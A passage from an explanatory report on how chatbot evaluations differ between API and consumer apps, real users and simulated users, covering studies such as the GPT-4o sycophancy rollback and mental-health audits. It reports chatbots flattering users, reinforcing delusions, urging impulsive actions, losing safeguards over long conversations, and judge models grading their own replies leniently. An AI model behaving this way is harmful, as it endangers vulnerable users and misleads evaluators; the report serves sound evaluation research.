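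The individual results show why a tester can't rely on this method. With the published instructions, Gemini 3 Flash Fast fell from 97.0% to 92.2% on ambiguous sentences, almost exactly matching its website score of 92.0%. On sycophancy, the same instructions lowered its score too far, from 85.8% to 55.9%, when the website scored 66.8%. GPT 5.3 Instant dropped from 88.3% to 63.0% at completing everyday scenarios, although its website scored 91.3%. The published texts may have been incomplete or out of date, and a tester who had only the API results could not have known which ones matched the website.

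Changing the temperature and a related sampling setting made no significant difference in any of eight trials. Changing how long the models reasoned made a difference in one trial out of eight. These trials covered only two benchmarks, social bias and everyday scenarios, and neither had the largest gaps. They did not test whether a longer reasoning budget would have changed the sycophancy results.

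The study's main limitation is that it matched versions only approximately. The researchers paired each product with the closest API name they could find, but providers don't disclose exactly which model answers on a website. Part of the gap may therefore come from a different model rather than the layers around it. An API result would be weak evidence about the product in either case, but the provider would need to know the cause of the gap to fix it. The study also tested one subscription level per provider and used exam-style questions, which are unlike most of what people type into a chatbot.

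### Sycophancy on four websites

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) provides some support for the sycophancy result. Klem and Peters collected 57,000 responses from four chatbots, using posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Across four kinds of sycophancy, rates were higher on the website for ChatGPT (81.6% against 63.6%), Claude (63.8% against 45.4%) and Gemini (57.4% against 47.1%), but lower for DeepSeek (60.5% against 68.3%).

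DeepSeek also produced the largest single difference. Klem and Peters described each quarrel to a chatbot twice, once from each side, and counted how often it cleared both parties of blame. DeepSeek did so in 82.3% of cases through the API but only 43.0% on its website. An API test would have nearly doubled DeepSeek's apparent sycophancy on this measure and understated that of its American rivals.

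The two studies disagree about ChatGPT. On the same measure, Klem and Peters found GPT 5.3 about 24 points more sycophantic on the website, but Wang, Baumann and colleagues found it 3 points less sycophantic there, a difference that could be due to chance. The two teams sampled different posts and may have used different kinds of account. Even "ChatGPT's website" is probably too vague a description of what a laboratory has tested.

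Later models also respond differently through the API and the interface. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), which includes GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, reports lower hostility on psychological questionnaires through the API.

### Twenty-turn conversations with ChatGPT

Tests that use single questions don't show how a chatbot behaves as a conversation develops. Kirgis and colleagues held 56 conversations of 20 turns each, half with ChatGPT-4o and half with ChatGPT-5. They took 14 opening messages from an earlier benchmark, including one from a user who believes that clocks and a tumble dryer keep time with his mind, and sent each one to both models by both routes. A language model played a trusting user who could be led into delusions. For the website conversations, research assistants copied the messages across by hand and used temporary chats, so memory had no effect.

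Two assistants marked each reply for four harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four helpful ones, such as recommending outside help. They scored each instance from 1 to 3 by strength. ChatGPT-4o averaged 12.70 points of harmful behaviour per reply through the API and 7.40 on the website. ChatGPT-5 did slightly worse on the website, averaging 2.26 points against 1.95 through the API. Average scores for helpful behaviour were higher on the website than through the API for the older model (2.39 against 0.29), but lower for the newer one (3.22 against 5.05).

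An assessor using only the API would have concluded that the newer model cut harmful behaviour by 85%, but on the website the cut was 69%. API testing exaggerated the improvement because the older model showed more harmful behaviour through the API than on the website, while the newer model showed less.

With 14 conversations in each group, the evidence is stronger for ChatGPT-4o than for ChatGPT-5. A rough calculation from the published standard errors puts the difference in harmful behaviour for ChatGPT-4o at 5.3, with a standard error of about 2.0, which chance is unlikely to explain. For ChatGPT-5, the difference is 0.3 with a standard error of 0.8, which could easily be chance. Its difference in helpful behaviour, 1.8 with a standard error of 1.0, is borderline. The claim that the routes differ in opposite directions therefore needs more conversations to support it.

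The assistants' scores agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 across individual behaviours and 0.52 for the harmful and helpful totals. Their chance-corrected agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.73 on whether a reply recommended outside help but only 0.20 on sycophancy and 0.13 on harmful advice. The main results did not change when either assistant's scores were used alone, or when a language model's scores were used instead. That makes the totals more credible than the scores for individual behaviours.

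The gap between the API and website versions of ChatGPT-4o also closed over time. The API version reinforced delusions and raised the emotional stakes from the start, while the website version was more cautious at first but behaved similarly after about turn 15. A five-turn test would have shown a large difference between the two and missed the website version's later decline.

One weakness of the design is that Kirgis and colleagues sent their API requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, stopped using OpenRouter after scores obtained through it differed by up to 10 points out of 100 from those obtained through the providers' own APIs. Some of the difference that Kirgis and colleagues measured may therefore come from OpenRouter.

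### Updates that reach only one route

OpenAI described the API version of ChatGPT-5 used in that study as pointing to whatever model the website was currently using. This makes it useful for following the product but not for repeating an earlier test. In August 2025, this version showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour on the 14 openings, but in early October Kirgis and colleagues found more helpful than harmful behaviour. ChatGPT-4o, which they tested in the same way, had hardly changed, so a fault in their method is unlikely to explain the difference.

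An update may also affect the website alone. Scarso and colleagues asked chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100. In October 2025, the website version of xAI's Grok 4 gave ratings from 10 to 92. Two weeks later, it gave ratings from 70 to 75, with no announced change of version. The API average was 24.8 both times, so a laboratory that monitored only the API would have reported no change.

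By February 2026, Grok 4.1 Fast rated one disputed claim at 75 through the API and averaged 5.5 on the website. The website average is misleading because 13 of 15 runs gave 0 and the other two gave 40 and 42. Other systems had gaps in the opposite direction or almost no gap. GPT-5.2, for example, averaged 20.0 through the API and 20.6 on the website. One claim and a few manual runs are too little to estimate a typical gap, but the results show that API scores can't be corrected by a fixed amount.

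### Eight hundred people and their own accounts

All the website tests so far used accounts with little or no personal history. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users, who pasted 13 prompts into their own accounts and copied back the replies. (Ho and Koyejo also worked on the 2026 comparison of benchmarks, but its Wang is a different person.) The researchers also sent the prompts to the same named models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the API.

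Nine prompts each asked for five recommendations, on subjects such as films, haircuts and restaurants. On all nine, users' own accounts gave more varied answers than the API. When asked which companies the user might like, the API named Tesla 93% of the time and the clothing company Patagonia 91% of the time, compared with 35% and 37% in users' accounts.

A provider may want recommendations to vary, since people have different tastes. Variation in factual answers is harder to defend. On one medical question with four options, the real accounts together received all four answers. But the researchers had picked factual questions that already drew mixed answers through the API, so the result can't show how often personalisation changes the answer to an easy question.

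The researchers then tested a larger set of 514 knowledge questions with simulated users, because paying real people to ask them would have cost too much. Each simulated user was either an earlier conversation from a public collection or a short invented description, placed before the question. Across ten such users, the same model's score varied by about 3.7 points, the gap between first and fifth place on a public leaderboard where the top two models were 0.6 points apart. Gemini scored lower with every simulated user than in any of the plain API runs.

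That is enough variation to reorder the leaderboard, but only if personalisation affects some models more than others. The invented descriptions made recommendations vary more than real accounts did, so they may also exaggerate the effect on benchmark scores.

The field data also have problems. Of 1,606 people who started the survey, 800 finished it, and those who dropped out often disliked logging in or found the chatbot slow. The researchers checked a sample of links to the original chats. Of the 32 usable links, 27 showed the correct response, four contained earlier conversation that should not have been there, and one had the wrong content. These errors are too few to explain a fall from 93% to 35%. But the survey told ChatGPT users to turn memory on and invited them to fill in their personal instructions, so some accounts may have been more personalised than usual.

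### Separating the interface from personalisation

The 58-point fall in Tesla recommendations combines the effect of using the website instead of the API with the effect of using accounts with personal histories. Wang, Ho and Koyejo did not test accounts without histories on the website, so their field results can't show how much of the fall came from each. The simulated users come closer to isolating the effect of personalisation, because they all ran through the API and differed only in the added history or description, but they are imitations of real accounts.

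By contrast, Wang, Baumann and colleagues switched memory off in their comparison of seven systems, so their 3.4-point result measures the interface without visible personalisation. Kirgis and colleagues also excluded memory. Neither result shows what happens to a user whose chatbot has stored a year of conversations.

An assessor could separate the effect of the interface from that of personal history by asking the same question through the API, through clean accounts on the website, and through users' own accounts. Suppose the shares for Tesla were 93%, 60% and 35% respectively. The interface would then account for 33 percentage points and personal history for 25. The variance split in the previous section also requires each user to ask the question several times, whereas Wang, Ho and Koyejo's participants asked each question only once.

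Once an assessor can measure how accuracy differs between users, a requirement would have to set a minimum for nearly all users as well as for the average. For example, a chatbot's accuracy might average 85% across users, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If accuracy is normally distributed, about 2.3% of users, or 23,000 in a million, would get less than 75% accuracy.

### Access to the product

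A provider that assesses its own app can look at every layer. An outside assessor normally gets an API key or an ordinary account, and neither shows what happened between the message and the reply. To test the product and explain the result, the assessor would need:

- permission to run automated tests through the app, with accounts at each subscription level
- a record for each reply of the model, hidden instructions, tools and filters that produced it
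- a way to switch single layers on and off
- a fixed version of the whole product for the length of the test, and notice of later changes
- a realistic range of user memories, which could be anonymised or synthetic.

Auditors may need permission from providers, whose terms of service may restrict automated use of their websites. Testing can also be slow. Wang, Baumann and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours. At that pace, a single account would take about ten days to run the 598 conversations of 20 turns from the section on sampling, and the provider could change the app in that time.

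Wang, Ho and Koyejo ask companies to share anonymised or synthetic user profiles that match the real distribution of users, and to explain how personalisation works. Synthetic profiles would protect privacy better, but the assessor would have to trust the company's claim that they resemble its users. Kirgis and colleagues ask for an API that reproduces the chat product as closely as possible. This would remove most of the manual work, though someone would still have to compare the API with the real website occasionally.

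### The case for testing through the API

API testing remains popular. In a review that Klem and Peters cite, 96% of 113 studies of sycophancy relied mainly on APIs. There are good reasons for this. The tester can often fix the model version and settings, send thousands of requests in an afternoon, and give another laboratory the program that sent them. Websites change their layout, block automated visitors and hide most of their settings. A laboratory comparing five suppliers' models for a hospital would also want to give each model the same instructions and tools, which only the API allows.

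API tests can also find faults that an app hides. If a filter blocks a model's dangerous replies, the app may look safe until someone finds a way round the filter. Testing the model without the filter shows how much the app's safety depends on it. It also shows how the model may behave in products that developers build without the filter.

A laboratory could combine the routes by running a large test through the API and repeating a random sample of the items on the website. Suppose a model passes 95% of 10,000 items through the API, and on a sample of 500 the website scores 3 points lower than the API did on the same items. The laboratory can then estimate the product's score as 95 − 3 = 92%. The precision of this estimate depends on how often the two routes fail on the same items.

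If the website fails every item that the API fails, plus another 3% of all items, the combined estimate has a standard error of about 0.8 points. That is as precise as testing nearly 1,200 items on the website alone. But if 5% of items pass only through the API and 2% pass only on the website, the gap is still 3 points and the standard error is about 1.2. The laboratory would have done almost as well by testing the 500 items on the website alone. In both cases it would have to repeat the comparison after an update to the API or the website.

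## What changes when real people take part

A test could reproduce every layer of an app and still leave out the user, who has to describe the problem, answer the chatbot's questions and decide what to do with its reply. Sending prepared questions to the model tests none of those steps.

### A medical trial with 1,298 people

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested those steps with adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten medical cases, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action for each. The five options ran from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the agreed answers, listed the conditions each case might involve. Participants read a case as though it were happening to them, chose a course of action and named the conditions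 they based it on.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines or trusted sites such as the National Health Service website. Each group supplied 600 responses, at most two per person. The researchers also gave the full text of the cases directly to the models.

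| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies a control group success rate of at most about 48%. The groups did not differ significantly on the course of action. Overall, 43% of responses were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

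A provider could not have predicted users' results from the models' exam scores. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions on the same conditions as the study's cases from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several instances, a model scored over 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching case, and the two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated. Tests with simulated patients also predicted users' results poorly.

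The participants were not ill, so they had less reason to be careful than a worried patient would. The models also date from 2024. The researchers expect newer ones to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether users would benefit.

### Where the exchange broke down

Some of the loss occurred before the models gave any advice. When tested alone, they named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but in conversations with participants they did so only 66% to 73% of the time. The researchers read 30 transcripts closely and found that 16 users had left some necessary information out of their first message. Seven of them mentioned further symptoms later.

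More was lost afterwards. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations on average, yet under 34.5% of the users' final answers contained one. At most

0.345 / 0.69 = 50%

of the users who had seen a relevant condition on the screen went on to name it. They had little help in choosing, since the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation and only 34% of those were correct. Of the conditions that users finally listed, 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

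If users kept naming only half of what they were shown, they would name a relevant condition only 50% of the time, even with a model that always mentioned one. A newer model might do better by asking more questions or by presenting fewer, better suggestions, but a test of medical knowledge would not measure that improvement in the conversation.

Small differences in wording also changed the chatbot's advice. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages. The chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

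### Instructions that arrive in pieces

People often leave out details at first, so a chatbot needs to recover when they arrive later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested this with 15 models and 600 instructions from existing benchmarks. The six tasks were writing code, querying databases, calling other programs, solving school maths problems, describing tables and summarising documents. Each instruction was split into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. In a maths problem about making snowballs, for example, the simulated user first asked how long it would take, then gave the numbers one by one.

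On average, the models scored 39% lower when they received the instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. The fall is relative, so a score of 90 would drop to about 55. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for calling other programs fell from 97.8 to 36.3. When the models received the same pieces as a list in a single message, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

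The models tended to propose a full solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then stick to their first attempt. The simulation made the task easier by allowing the model several attempts and ending the conversation as soon as one was correct. It also always supplied enough information in the end, which real users may not do. But real users rarely reveal exactly one fact per message, which makes the simulation less realistic. Even so, splitting an instruction into just two pieces made GPT-4o and a smaller version of it much less reliable.

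### Ability and unreliability

Laban and Hayashi ran every instruction ten times in each format so that they could divide the loss into two parts. A model's aptitude on an instruction is the 90th percentile of its scores, meaning roughly what it achieves in a good run. Its unreliability is the distance between good and bad runs:

U = P₉₀ − P₁₀.

When instructions arrived in pieces, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%. The researchers conclude that the models mostly keep their ability but can no longer use it reliably.

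This conclusion depends heavily on how percentiles work with pass-or-fail tasks, which were four of the six. Under the usual calculation, a model that solves an item in eight runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100, and so does a model that solves it in only two. A model's success rate could therefore fall from 80% to 20% without any recorded loss of aptitude, while a fall from nine successes to eight would raise unreliability from 10 to 100. The data support the narrower claim that models often fail an item in some conversations but still solve it in others.

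Lowering the temperature doesn't make models reliable when users give an instruction in pieces. A temperature of zero cut unreliability by 50% to 80% in the two GPT-4o models when the whole instruction was in one message, but about 30 points of unreliability remained when the instruction was split across messages, even with the simulated user's temperature also set to zero.

### The same test on newer models

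According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the experiment with models from GPT-5 onward and found that the average loss had fallen from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on programming tasks.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran a version of the test on five models. The loss ranged from 13.7 points out of 100 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22.4 for Qwen3-14B, a small open model. These are absolute points, so they can't be compared with the 39%. GPT-4o was tested in both studies and lost about 28 points in the original experiment but 19.3 in the new one, so part of any apparent improvement comes from differences in method. Within the new study, GPT-5.6 Luna still lost less than GPT-4o. The primary runs used a temperature of zero and did not repeat each item ten times, so they cannot show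 whether the balance between ability and unreliability has changed.

Li and colleagues also tested how much a model's own earlier replies affect the outcome. They replaced all the replies before the last one with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages and let the model answer again. On pass-or-fail tasks, 303 of 595 failed conversations then passed, but 195 of 1,329 successful ones failed. Some of those changes would have happened in any rerun, but a control on 40 selected conversations with Qwen3-14B found a gain beyond that from rerunning alone. Deleting the earlier replies would not be a safe fix, because some of them help.

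*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a similar loss beyond the original tasks, on questions that require several linked facts, whether or not the model could look up documents. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses series of questions from real patients, GPT-5's average score dropped from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. GPT-4o's fell less, from 58.2 to 50.2, so the newer model's lead roughly halved. However, follow-up questions may be harder than first questions, and this comparison does not hold the task constant as the experiments with split instructions do.

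### Two weeks of a user's history

People also bring their past conversations to a chatbot. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of conversations between a study chatbot and 38 students at US colleges, who sent an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, with and without a student's history, and measured how often the replies avoided telling the person they had done something wrong.

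A short memory profile of the user increased this form of sycophancy by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini. In Llama 4 Scout, the conversations themselves increased it by 25%, but the profile had no significant effect. Neither had a significant effect on GPT 5.1. An assessor therefore can't assume that memory makes every product more sycophantic, or adjust the results of a memory-free test by a standard amount.

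Some of the effect had nothing to do with the individual user. Invented conversations raised sycophancy by 15% in Llama 4 Scout and 9% in Gemini 2.5 Pro. An auditor who compared only an empty account with a real one would attribute this increase to personalisation. All the histories came from conversations with GPT 4.1 Mini, so the other models were given replies they had not written. Histories built up with each model might have stronger or weaker effects.

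Jain and colleagues also asked the students to rate explanations of political topics. The explanations moved closer to a student's views only when the model could infer those views from the history. GPT 4.1 Mini inferred them at least somewhat accurately for 71% of participants and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%. Only the students could judge whether an explanation reflected their views, which is a reason to use real people even when a program can score everything else.

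### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI tested one update with real users but had to withdraw it within days of its release. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April. The new version flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's hidden instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

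OpenAI had tested the update in several ways. It ran automated evaluations of maths, coding, personality and general usefulness, and safety evaluations that focused on malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Its experts also talked with the model. The company then ran an A/B test, giving a small number of ChatGPT users the new version and comparing their ratings, preferences and patterns of use with those of users who had the old one.

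The automated results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some of the experts felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but their checks did not explicitly cover sycophancy, and none of the evaluations used to decide on release measured it. OpenAI released the new version based on the user data.

A larger A/B test would probably have made the wrong conclusion look better supported. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test then treated similar approval as evidence of success, so a chatbot that tells people what they want to hear would do well in both training and testing. The medical trial avoided this problem because doctors had decided the right answers beforehand, regardless of what participants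 thought of the advice.

In its first explanation, reprinted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use changes over time. A user may enjoy a flattering reply and regret the decision it encouraged a month later, but an A/B test that ends within days can record only the first reaction.

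OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block releases over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the user data look good. It also planned to give more weight to its experts' impressions, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce small updates, which it had not done in this case.

### Safeguards in long conversations

Short tests can also miss failures that emerge in longer conversations. In August 2025 OpenAI said that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. The website version of ChatGPT-4o likewise became less cautious over the 20-turn conversations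 described earlier.

Users can also move towards a crisis and back again, sometimes within one conversation, according to *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for a workshop of AI companies and clinicians. A test message labelled "low risk" may therefore need a different reply at turn 40 than at turn 1. Most AI systems also have no access to a user's past behaviour, which is the strongest predictor of suicide.

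Controlled trials are hardest to run where they would matter most. Researchers can't ethically recruit people in crisis and assign half of them to a chatbot that may fail, so they have to use volunteers who play a part, past conversations or data from actual use. Public collections of conversations are of little use for studying long conversations. Jain and colleagues note that WildChat, a commonly used collection, averages only 2.5 turns per user.

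### Controlled trials, interviews and red teaming

A controlled user trial measures whether people do better or worse with the system. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend at least three conditions: people with their ordinary tools, the AI system alone, and people using the system. They designed this for dangerous tasks, where the concern is that a model makes its user more capable of causing harm, but it works equally well for helpful ones. Two ratios then summarise the result:

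uplift = people with AI / people without AI,

synergy = people with AI / the better of people alone and AI alone.

In the medical trial, people given a chatbot were worse at naming conditions than people using their usual sources. The uplift, their score divided by the control group's, was about 0.345/0.48 ≈ 0.7. The synergy, their score divided by the models' own, was about 0.345/0.949 ≈ 0.36. Finding both results required a control group and the models' own scores.

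Such a trial can be fairly cheap if the task is short. Bean and colleagues paid £2.25 per participant, or about £2,900 for the final sample, plus the cost of the doctors, software and researchers' time. The 200,000 simulated conversations in the experiment with split instructions cost about $5,000, or 2.5 cents each. Longer exposure costs more per person, and the students who supplied two weeks of history received $75 each.

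Another laboratory could repeat the medical trial closely, because the researchers registered their plan in advance and published the cases and conversations. With 600 responses and a success rate of 43%, the standard error is about 2 points, so two trials of the same system could easily differ by up to 5.7 points. Reusing the published cases to test new models is a problem, because those models may have trained on them. The two-week study is harder to repeat exactly because the students' individual queries remain confidential.

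Interviews with real users can reveal problems that an assessor did not think to measure. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada et al., 2026) describes a tool that writes research reports suited to the reader's interests. The tool did well on automated measures with synthetic users. The researchers then watched 21 real users work with it for 90 minutes each and found nine kinds of error that those measures had missed, such as overstating how much a user knew. The participants still found 73% of the output satisfactory. Twenty-one people are too few to estimate how common each error is among researchers generally, but an assessor could use the list to decide what a larger trial should measure.

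In red teaming, people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. This can prove that a failure is possible, but it doesn't estimate how often ordinary users will encounter it. Vaccaro and colleagues criticise testers for stopping as soon as harmful text appears, without checking whether anyone could use it or could have found the same thing through a web search. They also find that companies publish too little detail for others to repeat the exercise. The cost depends mainly on expert time, and the result depends on the experts' skill, so a second team that finds nothing may have tested a safer system or may just have been less inventive. Testers can save successful attacks and rerun them after an update, but a model that now resists those attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones.

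### ARIA and Singapore's assurance pilot

In field testing, evaluators observe people using a system much as they would in ordinary life. NIST made it one of three levels of testing in its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which began in 2024. The other two are model testing, which checks whether an application can do what its developer intends, and red teaming, in which testers try to get past its guardrails. The pilot used harmless tasks. In one, an application had to discuss television series without giving away the plot, as a stand-in for protecting more sensitive information.

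ARIA's method combines judgements of the conversations with testers' reports of their experience. Comparing the two would have helped in the GPT-4o case, because testers' satisfaction can differ from annotators' verdicts. Results can also differ between the three levels. An application might reveal an ending in 1% of prepared conversations, 5% of ordinary ones and 30% of attacks. All three figures could be correct, but averaging them would make no sense because the 30% depends on who attacked and how long they tried.

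This approach is expensive because each application needs human testers at two of the three levels, and someone has to judge their conversations. Another laboratory can reuse the tasks, the instructions and the marking scheme, but not the conversations, because its testers will write different messages.

In 2025 Singapore's media and technology regulator and the AI Verify Foundation ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing companies. The pairs tested applications that were already in use or close to it, and decided which risks mattered for each one and how to measure them. People contributed mainly as experts who chose the risks, helped produce test cases and checked automated judgements, so the pilot was closer to a technical assessment with human oversight than to a trial with the public.

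The pilot showed that ready-made test data rarely suit a particular application. Much of the cost therefore comes from designing the test, and the organisation can recover some of it by reusing the test after an update. Comparing products is harder, because results have no common scale when one pair measures the accuracy of medical summaries and another looks for unsuitable replies to customers. ARIA's shared tasks make comparison easier, but a good score on a task about television plots is weaker evidence about a hospital's own system than a test designed for that system.

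### Trials and frequent releases

One objection to human trials is that they take too long. Bean and colleagues collected their data between 21 August and 14 October 2024, and the study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. By then, OpenAI and its competitors had replaced the models several times. A provider that updates its chatbot every month can't wait that long for results.

Most of the delay came after the data collection, and a provider testing its own product doesn't need to wait for a journal. The length of the trial depends on the size of the change the provider wants to detect. Suppose half of a medical chatbot's users currently choose correctly, and the provider wants a 95% chance of noticing if a new version makes them worse. To detect a fall to 40%, it needs about 640 independent responses for each version. At the pace of the medical trial, about 44 responses a day,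 collecting both sets takes a month. To detect a fall to 45%, it needs about 2,600 for each version, which takes four months. Faster recruitment would shorten both trials, but detecting a smaller change would still require more responses.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose forecasting the results for minor updates. Researchers would use past trials to fit an equation of the form

uplift ≈ β₁ × benchmark 1 + β₂ × benchmark 2 + …,

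and then put in the new model's benchmark scores. They would run new human trials as spot checks, or when the forecast crossed a limit set in advance.

In the medical trial, benchmarks largely failed to predict what happened with users, so there was little relationship for an equation to capture. Three models are also far too few to fit one. The proposed forecasting may work better for other tasks, and would save a great deal of time if it did, but someone would first have to run human trials on many models and show that the equation predicts the result for the next one. It would also be weakest for an update that changes a model's conversational style but not its knowledge, as the GPT-4o update mostly did.

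A provider could instead keep a trial running permanently, with new participants arriving every week and a random half of them using the next version. The tasks, the recruitment and the marking would already be in place when an update was ready. Serious failures would show up early, and the provider could hold back any version until it had enough responses. The provider of a chatbot that advises patients about medicines can also release new versions less often. Few patients need a new model every month, and yearly releases leave enough time to test each version with people.

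## Simulated users and auditors that adapt

A language model that plays the user replies within seconds and costs a few cents per conversation. A provider can therefore test every release with simulated users, even in situations where it would be unethical to place a volunteer, such as a suicidal crisis. Unlike a replayed log, a simulated user also reacts to the version under test. But the assessor also has to rely on the model that plays the user and, usually, on another that marks the result.

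### From persona to failure rate

The procedure has six steps:

1. The tester writes personas and opening situations. For a chatbot that advises patients about medicines, one persona might be a woman of 80 who mixes up two of her tablets, and the situation might be a missed dose.
2. A language model receives the persona and a goal, then plays the user, writing each message after it has received the chatbot's last reply.
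3. The tester records the whole conversation, along with the model versions and settings.
4. A judging model grades the conversation against a rubric, which describes what counts as good or harmful behaviour.
5. Experts grade a sample of the same conversations without seeing the judge's scores, and the tester measures how well the two agree.
6. The tester reports results for each persona and each turn, and how much they vary when the same persona tries again.

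The breakdown by type of persona in the last step matters because the tester decides how many personas of each type to include, so an average over all of them depends on that choice as much as on the chatbot.

### SIM-VAIL

SIM-VAIL, described in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), applies this procedure to mental health. It combines five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as agreement with a belief, permission for a risky action or closeness to the chatbot itself. Three psychiatrists wrote the resulting 30 profiles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each profile three times against each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. It was instructed to stay in character and to draw the chatbot into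 a safety failure. Each conversation ended when Claude judged that it had succeeded, or after ten turns.

Claude Opus 4.5 then graded each conversation from 1 to 10 on 39 kinds of behaviour, 13 of them related to mental health. Concerning behaviour was most severe with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, and least severe with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. Simulated users with obsessive-compulsive disorder still received worrying replies when they sought dependence on the chatbot or help with a risky plan, which an average over all six intents would have hidden. Behaviour also became more concerning as conversations went on. Newer versions of most chatbots did better than older ones, but newer versions of xAI's Grok did not.

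The researchers also reran about 500 conversations from the first seriously concerning reply, once with that reply unchanged and once with a safer reply in its place. After the safer reply, the chatbot's next five replies were about 0.4 points less concerning on average. The effect is small, but it fits the evidence from split instructions that a chatbot's earlier replies influence its later ones.

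To check the judging model's ratings, 27 doctors rated single exchanges, giving 488 ratings. The correlation between a doctor's ratings and the model's was 0.49, compared with 0.41 between two doctors. The model therefore did about as well as another doctor, but the doctors' low agreement with each other makes their ratings a weak standard. None of the ten who named a specialty was a psychiatrist. The study's lead author, a psychiatrist, graded 270 whole conversations and agreed with the model more closely, but he had helped to write the profiles.

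The choice of judge can also favour particular products. Weilnhammer and colleagues had four of the tested models grade the conversations and found that each was more lenient towards its own replies than the other judges were. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had played the users, had the best (lowest) score of the nine chatbots, at 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. When GPT-5 took over as both user and judge, Sonnet's score rose to 1.9. The researchers conclude that Sonnet still came first, but they compare its new score with GPT-5's score from the original audit. The new test supports the finding that Sonnet was fairly safe, but not the size of its lead.

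These scores do not estimate how often patients receive harmful replies, because the simulated users were trying to provoke such replies. The researchers also tested the chatbots through the API, not the consumer apps.

### EMPATH

*EMPATH* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) used fewer conversations but examined the grading more closely. The benchmark has 140 opening instructions and 34 personas, in Mexican Spanish and US English. In one case, a woman insists she is just a little tired, but mentions in passing that she has not eaten for three days and has given her cat away. A simulated user can keep up this contradiction for several turns and deny being in crisis if the chatbot asks.

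The main test covered GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model had one conversation in Spanish for each of 19 measures, making 57 conversations in all. The average scores were close, at 8.79, 8.63 and 8.05 out of 10 respectively. The same judging model then regraded the conversations with a stricter rubric, which replaced each general score with five yes-or-no questions, such as whether the chatbot had asked at least one question to assess the person's safety. The overall average fell from 8.49 to 7.14, and Claude Opus 4.7 moved ahead of GPT-5.5. A requirement to score "at least 8" would therefore mean little unless it also specified the rubric. Changing the judge made less difference, as a judging model from another company came within one point of the first on 93% of scores and put the three models in the same order.

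Results varied widely when the conversations were repeated. Claude Opus 4.7 scored from 2 to 10 on providing crisis resources in five runs of the same scenario. GPT-5.5 scored 6 on recognising a crisis in the main test but averaged 9.4 over five reruns. In another scenario, a man mentions that his father beat him as a child and then changes the subject. DeepSeek V4 Pro brought the beatings up again in three of ten runs. Ten runs are enough to show that the problem recurs but too few to measure how often, since the 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65%.

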